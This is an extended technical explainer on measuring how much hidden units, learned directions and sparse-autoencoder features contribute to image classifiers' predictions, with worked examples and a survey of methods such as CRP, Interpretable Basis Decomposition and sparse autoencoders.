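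To say what percentage of the score comes from ears, we need a definition whose shares add up to the total, such as the Shapley value or integrated gradients. But these give 0.5 in both cases, so they don't distinguish a unit the network could do without from one it couldn't. Reporting ablation scores alongside one of them shows the difference. If the ablation scores add up to much less than the total, the units duplicate each other, and if they add up to much more, the units depend on each other.

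Activation times gradient agrees with ablation in the table only because of the values chosen. If a single unit has an activation of 2 and the score is $\min(1,a)$, the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient gives the unit no contribution, although removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. The method can also overstate a contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a neuron that subtracts 10 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. At an input of 9.9, the output and the contribution are both 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but activation times gradient is 10.1, about a hundred times what ablation would give.

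The Shapley value and integrated gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(a_1,a_2)$ with $a_1=1$ and $a_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a_1$, because $a_1$ stays the smaller of the two as both rise proportionally from zero, and so it sets the output. The Shapley value gives each unit 0.5, because whichever unit is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

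They nevertheless tried to single out integrated gradients by proving that no comparable method meets certain reasonable conditions, such as treating interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they repair the argument with four other sets of conditions. Such proofs show what a method commits us to, but they can't settle the dispute over $\min(a_1,a_2)$, since anyone who prefers the equal split can reject one of the conditions.

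### The baseline

So far the baseline has been zero. A common alternative is each unit's average activation over many images, $\bar{x}_n$. Even for a plain weighted sum, this changes the contribution from $w_n x_n$ to $w_n(x_n-\bar{x}_n)$, which can have the opposite sign.

In the ski resort example, the unlabelled unit had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.2, so it contributed 0.8. If its average activation is also 4, its contribution relative to the average is 0, because it adds the same 0.8 to a typical image's score. The "bed" unit had an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −0.6, so it contributed −0.3. If its average activation is 1.5, its contribution relative to the average is −0.6 × (0.5 − 1.5) = +0.6. The unit now counts as evidence for a ski resort instead of against it, because the photograph activates it less than usual.

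The baseline also determines how much the definitions disagree. Suppose the snout and ear units both have an average activation of 0.5, and we use that average as the baseline (for activation times gradient, this means multiplying the gradient by the distance from the average). When either unit is enough, the score is already 1 at the baseline, so there is nothing left to explain and all four definitions give each unit 0. When the network needs both, the score is 0 at the baseline and all four give each unit 0.5. The disagreements in the table came entirely from the bend in each function. That bend lies at the average, so both functions are straight between the average and the actual activations. A baseline closer to the photograph therefore tends to produce less disagreement, but it also explains a smaller difference in the score.

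Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline by asking what we want to measure differences against. A baseline of zero helps explain why the network gave this class any score at all. It also guarantees that a unit with zero activation gets zero contribution, which Khakzar and colleagues consider correct because such a unit has detected nothing in the image. To explain why this photograph scored higher than others, we can use the unit's average activation as the baseline.

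A third option is to run a neutral image through the network and use the resulting activations as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. This differs from setting each unit's baseline to zero, because most layers add constants that can activate a unit even when the image is black.

No ordinary photograph sets every unit in a layer to zero, and the mixtures of actual and baseline values that the Shapley value requires may be just as unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures could produce misleading contributions because nothing like them occurred in training. Khakzar and colleagues found a related problem when they looked for a small set of units that could reproduce a VGG-16's output alone. Such a set can be sufficient for a prediction even if its units played no part in the original one. To show this, they deliberately designed a search that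 removed active units one by one. Of the top tenth of units it selected, about 69% had been inactive for the original photograph and became active only because the search had removed others.

### Early channel attribution

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the first full explanations built from hidden units. It uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose units seemed unusually easy to interpret, and measures each unit's contribution as activation times gradient. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, an interactive display shows which units contributed most to a class and where in the photograph each was active. Readers can select a unit to see which units in the layer below contributed to it.

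The display represents each unit by an artificial image that activates it strongly, because Olah and colleagues thought that words lose too much detail. For instance, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units that seem to respond to ears of slightly different length and droopiness. An explanation in which they are all labeled "floppy ear" can't show why one supports a class more than another.

They acknowledged a weakness in their contribution scores. If the output depends on interactions between units, a unit's share can depend on the route taken from the baseline, as when the first of two duplicate units gets all the credit. They argued that this is not a problem between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, their only support was their experience that the contributions of high-level units were more consistent than those of pixels. One ordinary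 layer followed by a weighted sum can compute either of the two worked functions, which suggests some caution here.

### A heatmap for each concept

Achtibat and colleagues extended relevance propagation so that it explains both which units mattered and where. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), sends the class score backwards as usual until it reaches a chosen layer. There it keeps only the relevance of one unit $c$, or a chosen group, and sets the rest to zero:

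$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(c)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to unit $c$ and 0 otherwise. The remaining relevance then continues down to the pixels under the normal rule. The result is a heatmap for one concept and one class. Its values add up to the unit's contribution, and the heatmaps of all units in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. CRP thus does for deeper networks what the table of units and positions did for class activation mapping.

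In the CRP example of a bird called the northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlights mainly the head. The separate heatmaps for each unit place "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and two kinds of dots on the body. The summed relevance shows that the dotted texture counted most. The researchers chose the unit names by interpreting sample images for each unit, since CRP does not produce labels.

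A unit's activation map can't replace a heatmap of the unit's relevance to a class, because the activation map also lights up where the unit's activity had no influence on the class. Achtibat and colleagues examined four units in a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the four activation maps overlapped considerably. But for the class "remote control", the two units for round buttons had positive relevance, the unit for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

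Relevance can also change how we interpret a unit. Achtibat and colleagues looked at several units that had contributed to the class "safe". The images that activated these units most suggested that they detected white strokes, but the images in which they were most *relevant* contained written characters. In the photograph of the safe, the units were responding to a watermark. Setting them to zero showed that the watermark had helped the classification but was not decisive. For other classes, one of these units helps to recognise a puma's whiskers or a spider's web.

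The main objection to relevance propagation is that its answer depends on how the network computes a function, and not only on the function. We can write $\min(1,\,a_1+a_2)$ in two ways:

$$1-\max(0,\,1-a_1-a_2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max(0,\,a_1+a_2)-\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1).$$

At $a_1=a_2=1$, the $\max$ in the left-hand version is zero, so the score comes entirely from the constant 1 and the two units get no relevance. In the right-hand version, the score is 2 − 1. The rule sends 2 back through the first term and −1 through the second. Each amount splits evenly between the two units, so each unit gets a relevance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

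Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic defect and require two networks with identical outputs to get identical contributions. This requirement is most convincing for pixels. An explanation in terms of units is meant to describe how a particular network computed its score, so some dependence on the network's internal structure seems legitimate. In this example, though, the difference between 0 and 0.5 comes only from how the rule handles constants. If the rule counted constants as inputs, it would amount to activation times gradient and give 0 in both versions. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise note that the original LRP rules match gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

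### Labels, contributions and maps in one method

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used pictures instead of labels, and with CRP people have to name the units themselves. Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, automated all three parts of an explanation, the "what", the "where" and the "why". To label a unit, they take the 40 images that activate it most and use CLIP to compare them with a list of words, such as 80,000 nouns. They subtract the similarity of an empty phrase like "a photo of" from each word's similarity, so that only the word itself counts. The unit gets every word that scores at least 95% as high as the best one. For a new photograph, WWW ranks the units by contribution, shows their labels and activation maps, and sums the maps, weighted by contribution, into an overall heatmap.

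The correct names are known for the output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50. For these units, 64.5% of the labels included the exact class name, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. Some of this advantage comes from allowing several words per unit, and the gap was smaller (0.42 against 0.36) on a score that penalises superfluous words. CLIP-Dissect did better on a scene classifier when the scene names were the only candidate labels.

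Ahn and colleagues describe their contributions as Shapley values, but their formula is

$$\left|\,a_n\,\frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial a_n}\right|.$$

WWW's formula is a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating a single unit, with the sign removed. It comes from Khakzar and colleagues, who presented it as an estimate of the marginal contribution and used integrated gradients to approximate the Shapley value. For the two worked functions, the formula would give 0 and 1 instead of the Shapley value of 0.5.

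The mix-up causes less error than it could, because Ahn and colleagues' example explanations use the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. Only pooling and a weighted sum follow this layer, so their formula gives the Shapley value for a zero baseline, apart from the sign. Losing the sign is more serious. In the ski resort example, the "bed" unit's −0.3 would become +0.3. The explanation could then list "bed" among the reasons for the prediction, and the heatmap would highlight the region that counted against it.

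WWW also averages each unit's contribution over many images of a class and compares the resulting class explanation with the explanation for a single photograph. For a correctly classified photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, the same "tench" unit ranked first in both explanations, and the heatmaps were very similar. For a misclassified photograph, the heatmap had a similarity of 0.19 with that of the predicted class and 0.47 with that of the correct class. In a test on many images, low similarity identified misclassifications better than low predicted probability did. The scores can therefore help flag possible misclassifications even where they fail to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

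*CE-FAM* (2025) trains a small additional network to translate the classifier's pooled activations, from all layers, into CLIP's representation of the same image, rather than assigning words to units. This gives a score for any concept that CLIP can express. The gradient of that score shows how much each unit matters to the concept, and a weighted sum of activation maps marks the concept's region.

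To measure the concept's contribution, the method replaces the pooled activations of its most important units (up to 20) one after another and records how far the probability of the class falls. The contribution is the area under the curve of these drops, and it is negative if the probability rises. The method replaces each activation with the average over all units in the layer for the same photograph, rather than with zero or the unit's own average. If a unit's activation is usually low, the replacement may be higher than its usual values.

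Removing units as a group accounts for duplicate units. If either of two "fish" units is enough for the class, its probability falls only when both are removed. However, two concepts that rely on the same units will each be credited with the same fall in probability, so the contributions don't add up to the total.

In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. *CE-FAM* found that "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when the researchers masked the yellow regions, the network classified the photograph correctly. This is good evidence for one photograph, but there is no general test because nobody knows the true contributions to compare the results with.

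In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (December 2025) introduced TEXTER, a method that turns the most important features into a short text. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses the activations of the classifier's units as features, only a few of which are active for any one image. It then selects the six features with the largest contributions according to integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and generates an artificial image that activates all six. Finally, it translates the classifier's response to this image into CLIP's representation and picks the closest of about 130 candidate phrases. For a photograph of a cat, TEXTER produced "whisker spots", while an older method that translates the features of the whole photograph produced "cushions".

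The artificial images preserve much of what the classifier used. A ResNet-50 assigned 83% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, and 92% when the researchers left out the autoencoder and used the units themselves. The evidence for the texts is weaker. TEXTER's phrases matched the artificial images slightly better than the older method's did (a CLIP similarity of 0.227 against 0.207, with 0.205 for randomly chosen phrases), but TEXTER had generated those images. The language models that write the candidate phrases are also given the predicted class, so nearly every candidate will sound plausible. Because the text merges six features, it no longer shows how much each concept contributed.

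The more elaborate contribution score makes no difference in these ResNet experiments. Only weighted sums lie between TEXTER's features and the class score, so integrated gradients again equals the activation times a fixed weight. The simple product that Zhou and colleagues used in 2017 would therefore have worked equally well for WWW and TEXTER. The choice of definition matters only in earlier layers or in networks like VGG-16.

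### Direct and indirect routes

Another way to deal with the layers in between is to build a network in which every unit has its own weight for each class, as Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021) did in *NeuroView*. They convert each unit's activations to values between 0 and 1, reduce them to one number by taking the maximum or average over positions, and connect the units from all layers to a single linear classifier. They then train the whole network from scratch.

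On ten scene classes, the new design lost little or no accuracy. A ResNet-18 reached 93.1% with it, compared with 93.7% for the original, and a VGG-11 reached 94.0%, compared with 92.9%. After labelling the units with Network Dissection, Barberan and colleagues added up the weights for each concept. Chequered textures counted most in favour of "ballroom" and sky most against it. These totals describe the whole class, but multiplying each weight by the unit's value for one photograph would give each unit's contribution to a single prediction.

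Such contributions cover only part of a unit's influence. A unit in an early layer also feeds the layers above it, which have weights of their own. Ablating the unit would change those layers' values too, so the score could change by much more or much less than the unit's direct contribution.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure all of these routes separately. They slowly turn a baseline image into the actual one and multiply the gradients along each path from a pixel, through one neuron per layer, to the output. Adding up all the paths through neuron $n$ gives its contribution,

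$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_n}\,\frac{\partial a_n}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ now measures how far the image has changed. The contributions of a unit's neurons add up to that of the unit, and those of a whole layer to the change in the output. This differs from integrated gradients within a layer, where every activation rises in a straight line. Here the activations take whatever values the changing image produces, so they are always a combination that some image can cause.

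The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but Liu and colleagues' search finds the strongest ones without listing them all. On a laptop, it handled a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about $10^{28}$ paths. In a two-input example, the path contributions matched the Shapley values, but integrating gradients doesn't guarantee this, as $\min(a_1,a_2)$ shows.

Breaking a neuron's contribution down by path can show why some strongly active neurons contribute almost nothing. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron was very active on images of the digit 3 but had hardly any net effect on the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths to that score included large positive and large negative contributions that cancelled out. These were about as large as its contributions to the scores for "9", which the neuron strongly supported, and "8", which it strongly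 opposed. A ranking by net contribution would leave this neuron out of the explanation for "3", just as it would leave out an inactive neuron.

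## What if a concept is spread over several units?

The explanations so far divide a class score among single units, but we can also divide it among *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units. If we replace the units with directions and adjust the class weights to match, the score stays exactly the same. In the ski resort example, the "snow" unit (activation 3, weight 0.8) and the "tree" unit (activation 2, weight 0.3) together contributed 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, one new feature is snow plus tree and the other is tree minus snow, both divided by √2. Rotating the weights in the same way gives contributions of 2.75 and 0.25. The total is still 3, but neither feature has an obvious name.

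### The case for single units

Zhou and colleagues used such rotations to test whether single units are easier to interpret than combinations of units. An earlier study had found random combinations just as easy to interpret. If so, labelling units would be rather arbitrary, since any other set of directions would yield about as many labels.

Randomly rotating the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces 256 mixtures of those units. Network Dissection matched 80% fewer distinct concepts to these mixtures than to the original units. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. When the full rotation was repeated ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, the number fell for both.

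Rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by rotating its own weights. Zhou and colleagues also checked that ordinary training works with rotated units. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, then reset and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

A network can classify equally well whether or not its units match concepts, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the units' labels are meaningful. Training happened to align the units with concepts. One likely reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which treats the units' own axes differently from all other directions.

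However, random directions are a weak baseline because each one blends all 256 units in this layer. The experiment doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen combination of a few units would match a concept better than any single unit. It also counts only the best label for each unit, so it doesn't show whether a unit that matches one concept also responds to others.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

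Some units clearly respond to more than one kind of object. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues found one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe both as generalisations. This is easy to accept for the first unit, since horses and dogs are both four-legged animals, but harder for the second. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

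A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) separates polysemanticity, a property of one unit, from superposition, a property of a whole layer. Even an untrained network with random weights can have polysemantic units.

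Suppose a layer with only two units has to represent three concepts. A dog activates the first unit, a car activates the second, and a flower activates both equally. A photograph of a flower then produces the same activations as a photograph of a dog next to a car. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, this ambiguity seldom causes errors, and the layer can represent the third concept without another unit. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once.

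Labelling each unit separately fails when a concept is spread over several units. Suppose a photograph of a flower gives an activation of 2 to each of two units, which Network Dissection might reasonably label "dog" and "car". If the class "garden" has a weight of 1 for both units, the class score is 4, and the ranked list attributes 2 to "dog" and 2 to "car". Both contributions are numerically correct, but the photograph contains neither a dog nor a car. More accurate labels for the single units wouldn't help much, because the two units identify the flower by being active together.

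### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

One solution is to start with the concepts and look for their directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this in 2018 with Interpretable Basis Decomposition. For a network that ends in average pooling and a weighted sum, the method has four steps:

1. Learn a direction for each concept. The researchers took 660 objects and object parts from the Broden data set. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations of all units at one position whether the concept was there. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to a length of one, are the concept's direction $\mathbf{q}_c$.
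2. Rebuild the weights of each class, $\mathbf{w}_k$, from a few of these directions. The method adds one concept at a time, always choosing the one that brings the sum closest to $\mathbf{w}_k$. The coefficients $s_i$ must be positive, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues considered negated concepts harder to understand. Whatever is left over is the residual $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{w}_k=s_1\mathbf{q}_1+\dots+s_n\mathbf{q}_n+\mathbf{r}.$$

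3. For a given photograph, multiply both sides by the pooled activations $\mathbf{x}$ and add the class's bias $b_k$. This splits the class score into one contribution per concept, the residual's contribution and the bias:

$$S_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b_k.$$

4. Compute the same products at each position instead of on the pooled activations. This gives a heatmap for each concept and one for the residual, and together they add up to the CAM heatmap.

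The first two steps happen once per network, and only the last two depend on the image. For networks with more layers on top, the method splits the Grad-CAM weights instead. These weights change with the image, so the choice of concepts also changes.

A positive coefficient means that more of the concept raises the score, but the contribution can still be negative, because $\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ can be negative for a photograph without the concept. The directions are also only as good as the classifiers behind them. The classifiers' mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for a ResNet-50 but only 0.63 for AlexNet.

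Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that CAM and the labelled-unit explanation are the two extreme cases of their method. If we choose no concepts, the residual is the entire weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$, and its heatmap is the ordinary CAM heatmap, with no labels. At the other extreme, we can use every unit as a separate direction, so that the direction for unit 3 has a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. The coefficients are then the class weights (which may now be negative), each contribution is again $w_n x_n$, and the residual is zero. Interpretable Basis Decomposition lies between the two, with several directions that can each combine many units.

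### An exact sum with a large unexplained part

The paper's opening example is a photograph that the network classified as a topiary garden, a garden with shrubs clipped into shapes. The contributions were:

| Concept | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

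"Hedge" and "sculpture" are what we would hope to see. The less obvious "tail" and "sheep" directions may also have picked up something real, since gardeners often clip shrubs into the shape of animals. Explanations like this can also reveal suspicious reasoning. For example, a VGG-16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the three largest contributions. On average, crowd workers found the method's explanations more reasonable than labelled units or plain heatmaps.

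The shares in the table add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but they would do so for any choice of concepts, because the method defines the residual as whatever the chosen directions fail to reproduce. If we replaced the seven concepts with seven random directions, the sum would be just as exact, but the residual would be larger. The sum is therefore only a check on the arithmetic, and we have to look at the size of the residual to know how much of the prediction we can put into words.

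In this example, the residual is nearly half the score, which is below the 65.9% average already mentioned for a ResNet-50. About two thirds of a typical explanation for that network was therefore a heatmap without a name. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that even a vast vocabulary might not eliminate the residual, because the network may use visual features that correspond to no human concept.

A small residual wouldn't prove that the explanation is right, either. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so any 512 directions can reproduce every class's weights exactly, as long as none of them is a combination of the others and the coefficients may have either sign. Even random directions would work, so 660 concepts could easily bring the residual to zero whether or not the network uses them. Allowing only a few concepts with positive coefficients makes it less likely that concepts the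 network doesn't use will give a small residual.

The individual percentages depend on which other concepts are in the list. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) relearned the 660 directions for a ResNet-18 and measured the angles between them. The average was 86 degrees, so most pairs were nearly independent, but the closest pair was only 45.5 degrees apart. When two directions are that similar, the method gives the one it picks first some of the credit that the other would have received.

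### Allowing evidence against a class

Because the coefficients must be positive, the method can't represent a concept as evidence against a class. If beds make "ski resort" less likely, that effect ends up in the residual unless other concepts happen to capture it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore allowed negative weights in *ELUDE* and replaced the single large residual with a few unlabelled directions that people can examine.

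ELUDE begins with human annotations of each photograph, which in this case mark 112 objects and parts as present or absent. It trains a linear model to predict the network's chosen class from these annotations alone, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It then adds a few directions from the network's features to predict what the annotations couldn't.

One test of this used a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With the scenes grouped into indoor and outdoor, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched the network's choice for 95.7% of photographs. With 16 groups of scenes, 29 concepts matched only 46.2%. Adding eight unlabelled directions raised this to over 75%, close to the 78.0% that a linear model achieved with all the network's features. The concepts identified 99% of the photographs that the network had classified as "home/hotel", but none of those it had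 assigned to seven other groups.

The negative weights are often informative. For example, the presence of sky lowers the scores for shops and restaurants, and for indoor sports. The unlabelled directions can also suggest concepts missing from the vocabulary. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used four of them, the photographs that most strongly activated one direction showed castle-like buildings. When they used only one or two, the directions didn't correspond to anything recognisable, perhaps because each had to represent too much.

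ELUDE's percentages measure how often the explanation gives the same class as the network, so they can't be compared with the residuals of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which are shares of the class score. (Ramaswamy and colleagues cite 65.9% as the share that the older method explains, but it is the share left unexplained.) ELUDE's labelled part also uses nothing from inside the network. A good match therefore shows only that the annotations predict the network's choices, which they could do even if the network had used something else that usually appears alongside the annotated objects.

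### Directions found without labels

Both methods need a large collection of annotated images and can find only concepts that somebody has annotated. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead looked for a better set of directions first and then named them. Their method does the opposite of the random rotation experiment by searching for the rotation that makes the features as easy to interpret as possible.

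An image patch that shows a car doesn't also show a sofa, so good concept directions should rarely be active together. The method therefore rotates the units until only a few directions are active at each position. It also requires at least one direction to be strongly active at each position and every direction to be used somewhere. Network Dissection then labels the new directions as if they were units.

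Doumanoglou and colleagues compared learned directions with the original units in four convolutional networks, using two scores. The first adds up how well every direction matches its label, measured by IoU, and the second counts each distinct concept only once. The learned directions did better on the first score in all four networks. On the second, they did better in three networks and about equally well in the fourth, a VGG-16. The rotation experiment found that units are better than random mixtures, but these results show that they are not the best directions available.

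Compared with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the directions found without labels did better on the first score but clearly worse on the second, because several directions often represented the same concept. This limits the number of concepts they cover, but it may be more realistic than assuming that each concept has exactly one direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses learned directions to explain single predictions, such as "beach house" or "bedchamber", by showing how much each concept contributed to the class score and mapping where that contribution arose.

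### Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't produce more directions than there are units, so it can't undo superposition. Dictionary learning doesn't have this limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its general form as

$$\mathbf{h}\approx D\mathbf{z},\qquad\text{with few nonzero entries in }\mathbf{z}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ holds the units' activations, each column of $D$ is a direction, and $\mathbf{z}$ gives the amount of each direction in this image. $D$ can have far more columns than there are units, because only a few columns are in use at a time.

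In the example with two units and three concepts, the directions are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "car" and (1, 1) for "flower". We can write the activations (2, 2) as 2 × dog + 2 × car or as 2 × flower. Dictionary learning favors the second version because it uses fewer directions. The "garden" class has a weight of 1 for each unit, so its weight for the "flower" direction is 2, and the explanation becomes "flower: 4" instead of "dog: 2, car: 2". This explanation would be wrong if the photograph showed a dog next to a car.

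CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a small dictionary of directions for one class at a time. It cuts photographs of the class into crops and records the network's activations for each crop in a table. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, one containing the directions and the other the amount of each direction in each crop. Neither can contain negative numbers, so directions cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. People can name a direction by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. To measure how much each direction matters, CRAFT randomly scales down the amounts, rebuilds the activations and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the class score is due to that direction.

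Sparse autoencoders, like the one in TEXTER, also learn a dictionary, but usually a much larger one that covers all classes. They learn to reproduce the activations from a longer list of numbers, few of which may be nonzero at once. In the notation used so far,

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\big(W(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{m},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the classifier's activations, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{m}$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ removes negative or weak values. Some designs simply keep the $K$ largest entries. Each entry $z_j$, with its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, is called a *feature* and takes the place of a unit. An autoencoder is faster to use than most older dictionary methods because it computes $\mathbf{z}$ in one step, while they have to search for the best $\mathbf{z}$ for every new input.

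If only a weighted sum follows the layer, we can split the class score among the features just as Interpretable Basis Decomposition splits it among concepts:

$$S_k=\sum_j z_j\,(\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j)+\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})+b_k.$$

The third term is again the residual, which comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It can be large for a particular class even if the error is small overall, because the class may depend heavily on what the autoencoder missed. The features also have no names at first, so people or an automatic labelling method have to name them, and any contribution from a feature that nobody can name belongs with the unexplained part.

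In earlier layers, the gradient can replace the fixed weight, as it did for units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using such scores only to shortlist features for ablation, because they describe the effect of small changes. *SALVE* (2025), which trains an autoencoder on the pooled activations of a ResNet-18, ranks features by their average activation on images of each class. This finds features typical of the class but leaves out the class weights, so a typical feature with a weight of zero could still rank first.

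### How interpretable are the new features?

Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders to find features that each have one meaning, but the autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct their input accurately with few active features. Several evaluations in 2026 tested whether the features are understandable. These evaluations mostly used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and don't have convolutional filters, so the results may not carry over exactly to convolutional networks.

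The most favourable evidence comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They trained autoencoders on six vision transformers and, for each of 559 images, selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction. They analysed responses from 377 people, who saw example images of a feature with heatmaps, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the six models scored between 71 and 86. A transformer trained on labelled images scored highest, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored lowest.

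People can therefore learn to recognise many of the features that matter most for a prediction. The scores may somewhat overstate this ability, since Colin and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 10% of all patches. Finding a feature is also easier than naming it correctly. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although independent descriptions agreed least for that model.

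Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether features from trained autoencoders are better than those from an untrained one or random activations. They used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the features to human annotations of birds and everyday scenes. They also created pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off accordingly.

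Trained autoencoders did clearly better on both tests, and the untrained and random versions scored close to zero on the image pairs. This is good evidence that training finds something real. But a popular "monosemanticity" score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, was nearly the same for trained and random features. Another common measure was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. High values on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a feature has a clear meaning.

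Klotz and colleagues also found that a concept is often still spread over several of the autoencoder's features. Combinations of up to three features consistently matched the annotations better than the best single feature did. On the bird photographs, even these combinations performed much worse than a linear classifier trained on the annotations, which suggests that much of the information about a concept is in the activations but not in any small group of features. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For one common design, adding features improved the matches with the annotations but made the responses to the image pairs much worse, and the researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

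Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with stronger baselines. They fixed either the autoencoder's directions or its activation patterns at random values, rather than leaving the whole autoencoder untrained. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They were also almost as good at detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and no worse when used to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The results show that standard scores can be high without a learned dictionary, though autoencoders for image classifiers may perform differently on the same tests.

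Good reconstruction does not replace such tests. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with every combination of three designs, three vision transformers and three data sets, 27 in all. The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations. To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model captions of image patches along with a feature's activations. The model generated an explanation of the feature and used it to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

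The captions lose visual detail, so part of this poor result may be due to them rather than to the features. In a small survey, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but with only 14 images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. It is therefore uncertain how well the low correlations reflect what people would understand. Still, the standard measures mostly did not agree with this score or with each other, so it is hard to choose an autoencoder using any one of them.

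These comparisons don't show how much an explanation improves when autoencoder features replace the original units. Colin and colleagues compared models with each other, and the random baselines show only whether training the autoencoder helped. Chiaburu and colleagues cite studies, mainly of language and protein models, that found autoencoder features easier to interpret than single units, and others that found the features unstable. For convolutional image classifiers, the clearest measured improvement over the original units came from Doumanoglou and colleagues, who used a simple rotation.

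### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction may also be the wrong way to represent some concepts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known group of curve-detecting units in GoogLeNet. Each unit responds to curves of a certain orientation, and together they cover the full circle of orientations, with some gaps. A sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps, but uses a separate feature for each narrow range of orientations. An explanation based on these features could list half a dozen kinds of curve without showing that they belong together.

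Fel, Jacobs and colleagues therefore group directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. A single block was active for curves of every orientation. Its overall activity shows how strongly a curve is present, and the balance between its directions shows which way the curve faces. In DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16.

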